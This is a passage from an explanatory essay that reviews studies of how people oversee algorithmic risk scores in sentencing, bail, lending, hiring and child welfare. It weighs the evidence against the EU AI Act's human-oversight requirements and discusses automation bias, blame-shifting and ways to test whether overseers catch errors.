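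Their later experiment, published in 2021 as *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 participants and asked for decisions as well as predictions. Some decided whether to release defendants, and others decided whether to grant government loans for home improvement. Risk scores made the predictions more accurate, but they also changed how much weight people gave to risk. In the release task, this increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, people became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. Both results would have looked like improvements under an oversight policy based only on prediction accuracy.

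The online workers were not judges, and their answers did not affect real defendants, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited professionals. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect.

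This is the most direct test of the assumption behind Article 14, and the result is discouraging. The decisions were simulated, and someone who handles applications to one company for years might learn to notice a pattern that a participant can't see in a single session. But discrimination is especially hard to spot one case at a time. If a tool rejects 40% of women and 30% of men with the same qualifications, each rejection may look reasonable, and the difference appears only when someone counts them. In interviews afterwards, participants also indicated that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which more training in how the tool worked wouldn't have changed.

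### Judges with risk scores

Field studies examine real decisions rather than hypothetical ones. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges began receiving risk scores statewide in the early 2000s. They compared defendants on either side of the score's cut-off, and sentences before and after the change. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

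One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants. The tool gave young people high scores because youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending. Many judges considered young people less to blame for what they had done and did not follow its recommendation.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail. If the score was low or moderate, they had to release the defendant without demanding money unless they gave a reason not to. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that racial disparities grew after the law took effect, partly because judges in counties with a larger White population followed the new default more often. Judges also overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants with the same moderate score, which added to the disparities.

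A made-up example shows why testing the tool alone would not detect this. A tool recommends release without bail money for 1,000 Black and 1,000 White defendants, all with moderate scores. The impact ratio of its recommendations is 1. Judges then override 40% of the recommendations for Black defendants and 30% of those for White defendants. As a result, 600 Black and 700 White defendants are released without bail money, and the ratio falls to 0.86.

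Reviewers showed different weaknesses across the studies. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment deferred too readily to a bad tool, while the judges in Kentucky overrode a recommendation selectively. A warning about automation bias might reduce deference, but it could make selective overriding worse by encouraging people to trust their own instincts.

### Blame without control

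In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Green argues from empirical evidence that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. Vendors and managers then escape responsibility, and the blame falls on a front-line worker who didn't choose the tool and can't change it.

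Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the Duke sepsis model, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator protects the organisation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. For example, if a caseworker must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day, they have eight minutes for each. If a wrongly flagged family later complains, the record will show that a trained person reviewed the case, so the caseworker can be blamed for the error.

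The AI Act addresses part of this criticism. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for ensuring that overseers have competence, authority and support. Article 15's accuracy requirement applies however good the overseers are, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate system by arguing that someone was watching it. But a regulator would have to examine working conditions to find out whether overseers actually had support, and the New York Comptroller's audit showed that an agency can do a poor job of checking even published documents.

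### What people add

The best reply to this evidence is that accuracy isn't the only reason to put people in charge. The Virginia judges made the tool less effective at preventing crime, but for a reason many people would accept. A model trained on rearrests can't determine how much punishment a 19-year-old deserves for a mistake. Likewise, technical skill can't prove that Amsterdam should have compared false positive rates instead of false positive shares, because the choice depends on what the city owes to different people.

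This reply justifies giving people the choice, but it doesn't show that the person reviewing the tool's output should make it. If every judge decides separately how much youth should count, two similar defendants may get different sentences. A legislature could settle the question once, in public, and leave judges to consider facts the tool doesn't have.

Experienced staff can sometimes use such facts well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child protection hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a software fault produced wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. A later study of the same agency, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial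 Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), found that relying on the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and White children, which the workers' decisions reduced to 9%.

Overrides therefore don't always create disparities. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, the hotline workers knew the job and had information from the call that the score left out. This suggests that a deployer could check whether reviewers have information the model lacks, because a person with only the model's inputs has little chance of correcting it. But a smaller disparity doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better, since nobody knows the true risk to every child.

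### Training, time and authority

Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say that an overseer needs enough literacy, training and authority to recognise when something is wrong. This claim is plausible, but few studies have tested it directly.

Some of the best evidence on training comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, but not errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If this also holds for AI systems, the Act's awareness requirement should reduce errors from false alarms more than missed cases, and the rule that two people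 must confirm a biometric match may add less protection than it seems to. However, the Act requires the two people to check separately, and the pairs in the simulator did not work separately.

Changing the procedure may work better than warning people. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI system. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it or request it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants liked these designs least, so an employer that lets staff choose the interface may end up with a less safe one.

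In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen varied how they presented risk scores, for instance by adding explanations or feedback, or by asking participants for their own prediction first. Some versions improved people's predictions. But in every version, participants could not judge the tool's accuracy well or rely on it more when it was right than when it was wrong, and bias remained.

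Teaching looks more promising for choosing metrics. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) worked with 18 people who had no AI training, again using the German credit data. Participants first described fairness in their own words. Researchers then explained existing metrics with illustrated cards and helped each person turn their idea into a rule that a computer could check. One participant built a rule about how often the model approved creditworthy foreign workers who had paid late. If the software couldn't express an idea, a researcher wrote the code on the spot. Participants saw how the model scored on their own criteria.

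The sessions, which took about 95 minutes each, show that people can turn a vague idea into a computable metric with an expert's help, which is more than most consultations achieve. Everyone received the same help, so the study can't show how much the teaching contributed. It also did not attempt the harder task of combining 18 sets of criteria into one policy, and the COMPAS theorems mean that some combinations can't be satisfied.

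Green proposes moving the burden of oversight from individuals to institutions. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or its representatives would then review the plan and approve or reject it. This process would be slow and expensive, but it would reveal a failure like the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment before it affected real applicants.

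An agency could collect some of that evidence by planting known errors among routine cases and counting how many the overseers catch. If they caught 12 of 20, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If they caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%. Small organisations would find it hard to run a test that large, just as small hospitals find it hard to test a sepsis model. Articles 14 and 26 neither require deployers to run such a test nor set a minimum detection rate for overseers.
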